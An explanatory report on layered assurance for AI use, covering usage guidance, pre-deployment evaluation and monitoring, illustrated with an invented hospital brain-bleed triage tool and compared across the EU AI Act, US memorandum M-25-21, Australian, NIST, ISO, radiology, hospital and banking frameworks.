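# Layered assurance for AI use: usage guidance, evaluation and monitoring

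## What layered assurance means and who takes part

AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence so that someone can justifiably rely on a claim about an AI system or its use. Organisations that adopt AI need good reason to believe that each use is acceptable, both when it starts and for as long as it continues. Many build this assurance in layers: rules on how staff may use AI, an evaluation of each use before it goes live, and monitoring of performance and design afterwards.

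### Assurance, testing, governance and compliance

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term "assurance" to accountancy and defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation. The IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013) extends the financial audit model, which involves three parties, to other subjects. A practitioner collects evidence about subject matter for which a responsible party is accountable, judges that subject matter against stated criteria, and reports a conclusion to the intended users, who would otherwise have to take the responsible party's word. The evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality.

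Layered assurance draws on safety engineering for the written argument now called an assurance case. Engineers who had to show that a plant or an aircraft was acceptably safe learned to set out the claim, the evidence and the reasoning that connects the two. Layered assurance also draws on banking for validation by people who did not build the model, a practice that US regulators wrote into their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7.

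An invented example helps distinguish these ideas. A hospital buys a tool that analyses CT scans of the head and flags those that may show bleeding in the brain, so that a radiologist reads them first. Radiologists still read every scan, and the tool changes only the order. All figures given for the hospital and the tool are also invented.

The final draft of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the joint vocabulary of three standards bodies, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. It describes a claim as a true-or-false statement that names a property, the limits within which the property must stay, the uncertainty allowed, and the period and conditions for which all this holds. "The tool is accurate" names only a property. For evidence to support or refute the hospital's claim, the claim would have to include the other parts too. For example,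 the hospital could claim with 95 per cent confidence that, for the next twelve months, version 4.1 of the tool at its present alert setting will flag at least 85 per cent of brain bleeds on adult head scans from the emergency department's two scanners.

Testing produces a result. For example, the supplier might report that the tool flagged 90 out of 100 old scans that showed a bleed. Assurance begins when someone asks whether those scans resemble the ones the hospital will take next month, who picked them, how anyone knows they showed a bleed, and whether 90 is enough. Testing the tool on a thousand more scans from the wrong kind of patient would do little to improve the quality of the evidence.

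Governance assigns authority. For example, a hospital policy may name the head of radiology as the person who can switch off an AI tool. The hospital needs such a policy, but the policy is not evidence that the tool works. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of AI in government* treats assurance as the part of governance that lets an agency understand whether its AI operates as expected and show with evidence that its use is safe and responsible.

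Compliance means meeting a rule. It can supply evidence for assurance, sometimes a good deal, but the rule may not match the claim being assured. A tool can meet every requirement for sale and still miss bleeds in scans from an ageing scanner on which the supplier never tested it. It can also detect bleeds very well in a hospital that has no lawful basis for sending it the scans.

"Audit" is harder to separate from assurance because authors define the terms differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a search for faults that looks at outcomes, mostly after deployment. In its account, assurance also covers the process that led to the outcomes, continues throughout a system's life and aims at improvement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a systematic examination that itself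 provides assurance. Within an audit, it distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation operating it. A buyer therefore learns little from seeing either word on a certificate without knowing what the assessor examined.

### The three layers

The first layer is usage guidance, an organisation's rules and training on which AI tools staff may use, for what, with which data and with what human checks. The hospital might bar staff from pasting patient records into public chatbots and require a separate evaluation for anything that affects the order or content of care. Because this guidance covers kinds of tools, an organisation can write it without knowing how well any one product performs.

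That knowledge has to come from the second layer, evaluation, which tests whether the system works for a defined use. The hospital would test the brain-bleed tool on its own scans, watch how the flags reach the radiologists, and decide before the tool goes live whether the results are good enough.

Specialised monitoring, the third layer, checks whether the system still works and whether it is still the system that the hospital assessed. Performance monitoring covers the first by repeatedly measuring how well the tool does its task. Design monitoring covers the second by tracking changes to the system and checking that its design still suits the use. The hospital needs both because either kind of problem can occur alone. A new scanner may degrade the tool's performance even when its software has not changed, and a supplier's update may alter the software without any effect visible in the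 first month's figures. Brundage and colleagues, writing about the most capable general-purpose systems, warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse when those conditions fail. An evaluation of a scan-reading tool with two updates a year will stay accurate for longer, but it is also valid only under certain conditions.

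No single standard defines these three layers, which organise practices found under various names in many frameworks. The UK government's introduction, for example, lists risk assessments, impact assessments, bias audits, compliance audits, conformity assessments and formal verification as techniques to combine over a system's life, with fewer for low-risk uses and more for high-risk ones. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary explicitly excludes services in continuing operation, which monitoring mainly covers. Claiming to have "layered assurance" therefore does not show that an organisation has met any particular requirement, and an assessor has to ask what the organisation does at each layer.

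### A configured system in a defined use

A model is a trained component that turns an input into an output. The UK government's introduction separates the model (for example, GPT-4) from the system that people operate (for example, ChatGPT), and both from the wider organisational setting. A deployer's assurance has to cover all three. It applies to a configured system in a defined use. The configured system is a model together with its prompts, tools, data sources, permissions, safeguards and workflow. The defined use is a stated task, setting, population, user and system version.

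In the hospital, the configured system includes the image-analysis model, the score above which it flags a scan, the software that passes scans to it, and the reading list on which flagged scans move up. If the hospital lowers the score needed for a flag, the tool will catch more bleeds and raise more false alarms, even though the model hasn't changed. If the link to the reading list fails at night, correctly flagged scans will not move up the list.

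Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to examine one component in isolation and treat the result as a finding about the whole. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Auditing large language models*. TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, has 817 questions from 38 fields, including healthcare, but a high score does not imply that a model will be truthful in a specialised field. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues still consider it useful to test models apart from any application, because such tests expose limitations that people building products need to know about. These tests inform an evaluation of a particular use but cannot replace it.

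Four measures show how far the setting matters even when the tool stays the same:

- Sensitivity is the share of scans with a bleed that the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of scans without a bleed that the tool leaves unflagged.
- Prevalence is the share of all scans that show a bleed.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged scans that do show a bleed.

Suppose the tool has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. The hospital first uses it in the emergency department, where 10 per cent of head scans show a bleed, and then considers also using it in an outpatient clinic, where 2 per cent do.

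| Per 1,000 scans | Emergency department | Outpatient clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 100 | 20 |
| Bleeds flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Bleeds missed | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 135, or 67% | 18 of 67, or 27% |

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

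Two in three flags are correct in the emergency department, but nearly three in four are false alarms in the clinic, and radiologists who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the flags. The calculation may also overstate the tool's performance in the clinic, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings. Bleeds in outpatients may be smaller or older and so harder to detect. The clinic is a different defined use, so the hospital would need to evaluate the tool separately there.

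The four measures describe the flags, not whether patients do better. Whether a flag brings a radiologist to the scan sooner, and whether the scans that drop down the list wait too long, depends on the rest of the configured system.

### The people involved and the evidence each holds

The developer builds or supplies the system, and the deployer uses it in its own work. One organisation can be both. Brundage and colleagues count a company as a developer of frontier AI if it trains a model from scratch or significantly extends one, for example by adding the ability to use tools. By a similar test, a hospital that connected a general language model to its patient records and let it place orders would have taken on part of a developer's work. It would then need some of the evidence it could otherwise expect from a supplier.

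The developer and deployer of the brain-bleed tool are separate, and they hold different evidence. The developer has the training data, the design documents, the original test results, the record of changes between versions and other customers' complaints. The deployer has local information that the developer cannot see: the scans, the scanner settings, the staffing at night, and the radiologists' final reports, which it can compare with the tool's flags.

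Users are the people who work with the system, here mainly radiologists. They know whether flags arrive in time, which flags they have learned to distrust, and what unwritten workarounds the department has adopted. An affected person is anyone the system's use has consequences for, whether or not they use it themselves. A patient may be the first to know that symptoms came back after discharge, and may not know that software had put the scan lower in the queue. Kim and colleagues include affected communities in their scheme, along with leaders, designers, developers, deployers and end-users, partly because earlier tools for evaluating AI focused on technical staff.

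The assessor is whoever judges the evidence. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), developers, deployers and outside firms can all do this. Insiders can get the records easily but may have an interest in the result. Outsiders have less to lose from an unwelcome finding, but they depend on others for almost everything except the tests they run themselves. Assurance firms told the UK government that they often lack access to the information they need. Their clients may withhold it to protect commercial secrets, because they put delivery first, or because they do not know what risks their systems pose. Some also fear that sharing too much would weaken their security.

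Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model or system underneath. That condition looks too strict for a narrow tool like the hospital's, since the hospital can compare the tool's flags with its own radiologists' findings. But local tests can't show the hospital what the developer plans to change in the next version or how the tool has failed elsewhere, so it may not learn these things if the developer shares little.

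In the IAASB standard, the "intended users" are the readers of an assurance report, such as the hospital's board, and they may never use the tool themselves.

### Other schemes that speak of layers or lines

Mökander and colleagues also propose three layers, but divide them by what the auditor examines. A governance audit examines the company that provides a language model, a model audit examines the model before release, and an application audit examines a product built on it. Results pass from one audit to the next. The provider states its intended and forbidden uses, the model audit records the model's limitations, and the application audit checks the product against both. Because an application audit includes tests before deployment and monitoring after it, it covers much of a deployer's evaluation and monitoring. Usage guidance has no clear counterpart in the scheme, because the governance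 audit examines the provider rather than the organisation whose staff use the product.

The three lines of defence, now usually called the Three Lines Model, divide work on risk among three groups. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, maintains the model and replaced its earlier paper in July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*). The revision keeps the basic structure, which *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises. Managers and operating staff own the risks of their daily work; specialist risk functions advise, monitor and challenge them; and internal audit gives independent assurance without making management decisions.

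Each of these three lines can take part in the guidance, evaluation and monitoring layers. In monitoring the brain-bleed tool, for example, the radiology department would count missed bleeds, the hospital's risk team would question the count, and internal audit would check that both had done their part.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries in which 75 per cent of respondents said that their organisation followed the three lines of defence model, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He still considers it plausible that the model can work, depending on how a company implements it. He reviews several criticisms, including that nobody may take responsibility when several people share it, and that the risk function may see only what operating staff choose to show it. Layers of guidance,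 evaluation and monitoring can have the same faults. For example, an evaluation team may assume that the guidance has already ruled out unsuitable uses, while the people who wrote the guidance rely on the evaluation to catch them.

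## General standards and legal duties to choose from

A deployer has to assemble its three layers from laws and standards written for other purposes. Which of these it must obey depends on where it operates and what kind of organisation it is. The EU's AI Act binds companies and public bodies alike, though most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A White House memorandum binds US federal agencies. Australia's governments share a framework but make their own rules under it. Any organisation can adopt the NIST framework or the ISO standards, which are voluntary unless a contract or another law requires them. Sector rules, such as those for medical devices and banks, apply as well.

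### The EU AI Act after the postponement

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as hiring or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. These laws cover medical devices, so the brain-bleed tool would be high-risk if it needs an outside body's assessment before sale.

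The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to the preamble, this was because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the authorities that would supervise and assess systems. Advice written before July 2026 may still give the old date.

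One duty at the level of usage guidance already applies to every AI system. Since February 2025, providers (the Act's term for developers and suppliers) and deployers have had to attend to the "AI literacy" of staff who work with AI. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union prescribes no form of proof, but a record of who received what training, and for which tools, would be the obvious evidence.

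The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the main duties for deployers. Once they apply, the hospital will have to follow the supplier's instructions for use and assign oversight of the tool to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It will have to monitor the tool's operation and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately, to the supplier first.

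Under the Act, the provider must assess the system before sale. Article 26 does not require the deployer to measure the system's accuracy on its own cases before going live. The deployer's closest duty is to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, as far as it controls them. The hospital would therefore have to consider whether images from its ageing scanner are the kind the tool is meant to read.

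As proof of oversight, the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, would look for a named reviewer with authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in, the route for escalation and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It warns that teams often point to an organisational chart instead. A general log retention policy is weak evidence unless it covers the system in question and someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

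Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies and private providers of public services that deploy most kinds of Annex III system, and to deployers of certain credit and insurance tools. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if the risks materialise. They send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the information when it goes out of date. The Omnibus lets them cross-refer to a data protection impact assessment that already covers the same points. Deployers can complete this written analysis without testing the system.

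The brain-bleed tool is hard to classify. As a medical device alone, it would fall outside Article 27. But Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients, and the tool sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans, which looks much like triage. The hospital would need legal advice, because if the tool counts as triage, the rights assessment could apply, and perhaps the earlier date.

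The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to do their own monitoring of high-risk systems, collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime under a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Some of the data may come from deployers, so the hospital's contract should state what it will send and what information it will get back. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan. Article 72 has not been postponed, but the rules that define a high-risk system have, so it can have little practical effect until they apply.

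The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market at the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble of the Omnibus, if one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A hospital could therefore buy a tool in 2029 that has not changed since 2027, and neither the hospital nor the supplier would have any high-risk duties for it. A significant redesign would end the exemption, so the hospital has a legal reason to track the supplier's updates. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

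### The US federal memorandum M-25-21

US federal agencies have heavier duties before deployment, and theirs already apply. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually cited as M-25-21, sets them out. Vought issued the memorandum as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the White House. It replaced one from the previous year, and OMB could replace it just as quickly, so an agency should confirm the current text before relying on it. The memorandum applies to a veterans' hospital run by the federal government but not to a private hospital. It does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its testing and monitoring rules.

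The memorandum gave agencies 270 days, until late December 2025, to develop a policy on acceptable use of generative AI. Most agencies must also list their AI uses at least once a year and publish a version of the list.

The stricter rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on, for example, a person's rights, health or access to services. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the minimum practices for such AI. Under the memorandum, AI for patient diagnosis or risk assessment is presumed to be high-impact. A veterans' hospital's brain-bleed tool would probably count, even though a radiologist reads every scan, because the flag largely determines the order of reading, which can affect a patient's health, and human oversight does not by itself take a use out of the category. An official who wanted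 to argue otherwise would have to do so in writing, and the agency would have to publish a summary.

Before deployment, an agency must test a high-impact system in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If it cannot see the code, model or data, it can query the system and observe the outputs, or give the vendor evaluation data and get the results back. The hospital would learn more from running the queries itself, because a vendor that holds the test scans could tune the tool to them. Vought's procurement advice, elsewhere in the memorandum, encourages agencies to check that vendors do not train on the test data.

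The agency must also complete an impact assessment, which has to include:

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process
- the quality and suitability of the data, and the model's capability
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- costs and expected savings
- a schedule for reassessment, including after significant modifications
- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development
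- the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

After deployment, the agency must carry out testing and periodic human review where feasible. The monitoring must be able to detect changes to the system, its context or its data, so it covers both design and performance. Operators need periodic training specific to the system. If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

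An agency can be excused from these rules in two ways. Its Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Limited pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. An assessor should look for both, but waivers are easier to find because agencies must generally publish a summary of each one or state that they have none.

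### Australia's framework and impact assessment

The national framework for AI in government sets common foundations based on Australia's AI Ethics Principles. It leaves technical detail and binding rules to the federal, state and territory governments, so a public hospital has to look for these in its own jurisdiction. According to the Australian Government, in 2022 New South Wales became the first government in the world to mandate an AI assurance framework. The NSW framework requires project teams to analyse and document the risks specific to their use of AI.

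The national framework suggests that staff start the assurance process when the project team identifies AI, when a vendor describes its product as AI, or when users or the public believe that AI is involved. These criteria are broad, so staff can avoid long arguments about whether an old scoring algorithm counts as AI.

At federal level, the Digital Transformation Agency supplies a tool for assessing the impact of individual AI uses. A team describes the use and its expected benefits, then rates the inherent risks. If the risks are low, the assessment can stop there. Otherwise the team answers further questions about topics such as fairness, reliability and safety, privacy, and how people can contest an outcome. Version 2.0 of the federal policy on responsible use of AI in government, which took effect in December 2025, phases in a requirement to assess uses that meet its criteria. The resulting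 evidence is a completed assessment for one use, much as under M-25-21.

### The NIST framework and the ISO standards

The *AI Risk Management Framework* 1.0, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, is for voluntary use in any sector. It groups the outcomes an organisation should achieve under four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture. Map covers identifying the context of a use and its risks, Measure covers analysing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them. Usage guidance belongs mainly under Govern and the evaluation of a use under Map and Measure, while monitoring draws on all four.

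NIST also publishes a playbook of suggested actions. Under Govern, it recommends policies that describe how the organisation tests and validates models, how often it monitors them and how it manages changes, and that cover AI bought from third parties. It also recommends an inventory detailed enough to show things such as when someone last refreshed a given model or how many models are in use. The evidence is whatever documents the organisation produces in following this advice, and NIST does not certify anyone.

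NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 of the framework for comment on 9 December 2026. The draft is named the "SI Risk Management Framework", after "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI of every kind. Version 1.0 remains the final text for now. The diagram published with the draft still shows the same four functions, so an organisation that has arranged its records under them can probably keep that arrangement.

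ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to direct its AI work, check the results and correct faults. The organisation decides which of its activities the system covers, records which of the standard's listed controls it applies, and justifies any it omits. The controls address all three layers, as they include responsible use, impact assessment, validation, and monitoring in operation. An outside body can certify the organisation after auditing evidence such as policies, risk assessments, internal audit reports and minutes of management reviews.

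Two companion standards followed in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals and society. A hospital can use it to structure an impact assessment but cannot be certified against it, because it is only guidance. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, so it concerns deployers only indirectly, when they decide whether to trust a certificate.

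### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who must follow it | Usage guidance | Evaluation of a defined use | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: deployers | All deployers for AI literacy now; deployers of high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | AI literacy measures; use according to instructions | Suitable input data; rights assessment for some; no local accuracy test | Monitoring of operation, suspension, incident reports, logs for six months |
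| EU AI Act: providers | Providers of high-risk systems, from the same dates | Instructions for deployers | Conformity assessment before sale | Lifetime data collection under a written plan |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies, with exceptions | Generative AI policy; annual list of uses | Testing, impact assessment, internal review and signed risk acceptance for high-impact uses | Periodic testing and human review, including for changes to system or context |
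| Australian framework | Governments, through their own policies | Common principles; local policies | Impact assessment at federal level for uses that meet the criteria | Checks that AI operates as expected; detail left to each government |
| NIST framework 1.0 | Nobody | Policies, roles and an inventory | Tests that the organisation chooses | Frequency and limits that the organisation sets |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | Policy and processes for responsible use | Processes for impact assessment and validation | Processes for monitoring, internal audit and correction |

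### Evidence about an organisation or about one system

The main choice for a deployer is between showing that it has sound processes and showing that a particular system is fit for its use. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses processes. If the supplier of the brain-bleed tool is certified to it, the hospital has some reason to believe that the supplier validates new versions, keeps records and follows up complaints. The hospital still does not know how many bleeds version 4.1 catches on its own scanners.

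M-25-21 requires evidence about individual uses, which is closer to what the hospital's board needs. But such a duty covers only the uses that somebody has identified. A hospital could have excellent evidence on its brain-bleed tool while another ward starts using a transcription app that nobody has assessed. This is presumably why the memorandum also requires a Chief AI Officer and an inventory, both of which would fit in a management system.

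A hospital with one or two AI tools would probably do better to start with evidence about each. It can borrow the contents of the M-25-21 impact assessment, which are public and mostly cover what a careful buyer would want to know anyway. With several dozen tools, the harder problem is keeping every file current as staff leave and suppliers issue updates, and a management system starts to be worth the expense. The further expense of certification is mostly worth it for organisations that have to convince outsiders, such as suppliers bidding for contracts.

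### Flexible frameworks and the decision they leave open

Uses of AI differ so much that detailed common rules are hard to write. A minimum sensitivity makes sense for a tool that looks for brain bleeds, but not for one that drafts appointment letters. To accommodate this variety, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft whose comment period closed in October, offers a four-stage method for an organisation to design an assessment around its own objectives, whether the system is a simple statistical model or an AI agent.

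The EU's experience lends this view some support. The AI Act relies on detailed technical standards to show providers how to comply. The late arrival of those standards delayed the duties for Annex III uses by sixteen months, whereas deployers have been able to use the NIST framework since January 2023. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a single binding template for providers' monitoring plans, partly so that providers could fit the plans to their own organisations.

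The flexibility of these standards becomes a drawback when an organisation has to act on its test results. Srivastava (2026) objects in *R-BED* that adopting organisations usually have to find their own methods for turning test results into a decision. In his account, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 define what an organisation should achieve and govern, but give no procedure for getting from a test to an authorisation. The NIST playbook has at least one such gap. It suggests that organisations document how much drift from baseline performance is acceptable, but gives no figure or method for finding one.

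Suppose two hospitals follow the NIST framework, and both want a tool that catches at least 85 per cent of bleeds. Each tests the tool on 100 scans that show a bleed, and it flags 90. One hospital deploys it because 90 per cent is above the target. The other waits because 100 scans are too few to rule out a true rate below 85 per cent. Both have measured the risk and documented their decisions, and the framework does not settle which is right.

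Binding rules do not necessarily close this gap. M-25-21 requires a test and a signature but sets no required level of performance, so two federal hospitals could disagree in the same way. But it does require a named person to accept the risk after seeing an independent reviewer's comments, which makes a poor decision easier to trace.

Srivastava proposes to fill the gap with a fixed procedure. Each piece of evidence applies to one exact configuration of the system and has an expiry date, and eight rules determine which of five decisions the evidence permits. An unresolved question never counts as a sign of safety. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the procedure leads to better decisions. As a simpler precaution under any of these instruments, a deployer can write down before the test what result it will require and how certain it needs to be.

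## Sector programmes in radiology, hospitals and banking

Some sectors have set up assurance programmes that organisations can follow. Three US programmes differ mainly in what they cover. The radiology programme covers each AI tool from the first request to its withdrawal, while the hospital programme covers how an organisation manages all its AI. Banking regulators focus on quantitative models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. In 2026 they relaxed guidance that had been in place for fifteen years.

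### Radiology, from request to withdrawal

In May 2026 the Council of the American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional society for US radiologists, approved a practice parameter for AI in imaging. A practice parameter is a policy statement on how to carry out a kind of work. The college wrote this one with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), and it takes effect on 1 October 2026. It covers generative tools and tools that analyse images, including those that sort scans by urgency. It does not cover AI that reconstructs images from a scanner's raw data or AI for purely administrative jobs such as scheduling.

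The version of the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that went to the Council makes a governance group responsible for each tool from selection to retirement. At least one member is an imaging physician able to lead the process, and the others bring skills such as IT, medical physics, data science and law. Members should be impartial about the tool in question, so a supplier takes no part in decisions about its own product, and a radiologist on the group who has asked for a tool should leave the decision to the others. The group records in its minutes each decision, any risk it accepts, and the conditions for undoing a deployment or retiring the tool. One person can fill several roles, and a small practice can borrow expertise from a regional partner or a supplier, but it will have to keep a supplier's help out of decisions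 about that supplier's own tool.

The practice keeps an inventory of its deployed tools. Each entry lists the version, the deployment date, the intended use and patients, the rules for which scans go to the tool, the protocol and results of local tests, training records and later monitoring data. It also identifies any predetermined change control plan, in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises certain future changes to a product in advance. Under such a plan, the supplier of the brain-bleed tool could make those changes without seeking new clearance, so the hospital would want to know what they are. The parameter does not list the alert threshold separately, but the hospital should record it because it affects the tool's results.

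A practice sets its own criteria for selecting tools, but they should cover clinical, technical and business matters. If it treats both children and adults but chooses an adult-only tool, it should document why and say how it will handle the children. The hospital could do this with a routing rule that keeps children's scans away from the brain-bleed tool. The college also encourages suppliers to disclose more than the mandatory instructions for use, including summaries of the training data, performance in relevant subgroups and why the software rejects some images. A hospital is most likely to get this information if it asks before signing the contract.

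Local acceptance testing comes next. The practice can test the tool in an environment with no connection to patient care, or let a few users try it before everyone gets it. The test images should cover a variety of scanners, protocols and image quality, so the hospital would have to include its ageing scanner. The practice must agree on measures of acceptable performance before the test and adapt them to the relevant groups of patients. The college does not provide thresholds or sample sizes.

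Users then need documented training and easy access to the supplier's instructions, with further training after each new version or change of intended use. The college recommends that only physicians who could do the task without AI and can judge the output use these tools. It also warns against using triage software for diagnosis unless the practice has made an informed decision to go beyond the approved use. Radiologists who use the brain-bleed tool therefore have to learn that a scan without a flag may still show a bleed.

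Once the tool is in routine use, the practice monitors it continuously and produces periodic reports. The reports cover accuracy, drift in performance, results for subgroups, whether the right scans reach the tool, and calibration (how well the tool's scores match the true frequency of the finding). The practice also logs when users accept, reject or override an output.

Someone must have the authority to take the tool offline, and staff must know how to work without it. The parameter suggests stop rules for three situations, all involving children: a significant fall in performance, repeated misrouting of scans, and a persistently high rate of overrides. A hospital that uses the tool only for adults would have to write its own stop rules, such as suspending the tool if it misses more than a stated number of bleeds in a month.

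### ARCH-AI recognition and the Assess-AI registry

A practice can apply for recognition as an ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI) to show outsiders that it works this way. The American College of Radiology's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* lists what the site must attest to. The site needs an AI inventory and a governance group with at least a clinical champion and a technical lead. Its cybersecurity or compliance team must check every model before it goes live, and local experts must assess models on local data. The site must also document its user training and have some way of monitoring performance. If it develops its own models without FDA clearance, it must say so.

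The attestation list is less demanding than the practice parameter. It requires a documented process for local testing but does not require the site to set its measures before the test. It also omits stop rules, although the American College of Radiology lists them among the areas where ARCH-AI guides sites. Anyone relying on ARCH-AI recognition should therefore ask for the dated test protocol and the stop rules.

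A recognised site must also register for Assess-AI, a national registry that compares the outputs of AI tools with findings extracted from radiologists' reports. The registry covers AI used for bleeding inside the skull, so the hospital could compare its results with those of other sites that use AI for the same purpose. If agreement between the AI and radiologists' reports fell only at the hospital, it would have reason to look first at its own scanners and settings. A site can register without sending data regularly or acting on the results, so an assessor should check both. The college writes the parameter, grants the recognition and runs the registry, so it has an interest in the whole scheme's success.

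### Hospital guidance and a certificate for organisations

Hospitals use AI well beyond radiology, for example to draft clinical notes, schedule appointments or prepare bills. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, addressed this wider field together with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with health systems, technology companies and patient groups. The Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, issued in September 2025, is high-level guidance with seven elements:

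- AI policies and a governance structure, led by people with suitable technical expertise, with regular reports to the hospital's board
- patient privacy and transparency, which includes telling patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care
- data security, including agreements that limit what suppliers may do with exported data
- ongoing quality monitoring, with more frequent checks on tools that inform or drive clinical decisions
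- voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events to an independent organisation
- assessment of risk and bias, including whether anyone has tested the tool for the populations it will serve
- education and training, both general and for particular tools and roles.

The list includes usage guidance and monitoring, but no element deals specifically with testing before deployment, which the guidance places under monitoring and bias. Under the guidance, a hospital should ask during procurement how the supplier tested the tool and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles local patients. The hospital should also make sure that tools have had suitable tuning or testing on local data. These steps would be a reasonable start for the brain-bleed tool, but the radiology parameter gives more help with the test itself.

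The guidance is more useful for deciding how to divide limited effort among many tools. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest asking how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performed badly. By that test, the brain-bleed tool needs frequent checks, while a scheduling assistant may need only periodic ones. A hospital can assign monitoring to its existing quality and safety teams, and its contract with the supplier should specify who is responsible for it. The supplier also has to tell whoever monitors the tool about updates, since an update may require an unplanned check.

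CHAI's playbooks turn the guidance into more practical advice and have eight elements instead of seven. In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification that covers five areas. Its requirements do not match the 2025 list one for one, so a hospital that wants the certificate should prepare from the current requirements.

The Joint Commission certifies organisations, not products, and the 2025 guidance explicitly does not aim to validate the effectiveness of AI tools. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, Joint Commission certification is evidence of how an organisation manages AI, not of how well the brain-bleed tool works. A supplier whose tool was bought by a certified hospital could not fairly advertise the tool as certified. To judge a particular tool, an assessor still needs its local test results and monitoring records.

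### Banking and the validation of models

Banks began this kind of work earlier, because a flawed model can repeat the same error across thousands of loans. The 2011 guidance SR 11-7 shaped how US banks validated their models until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC also rescinded its handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

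SR 26-2 applies to complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. How much work a model needs depends largely on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that serve regulatory requirements or manage financial risk are generally more material. If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may need to do little more than identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

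Materiality is separate from inherent risk, which comes from the model's assumptions, complexity and data. A simple model can be highly material if a bank uses it for all its mortgages. The Federal Reserve also asks banks to consider risk across models, because models that share data or assumptions can fail together.

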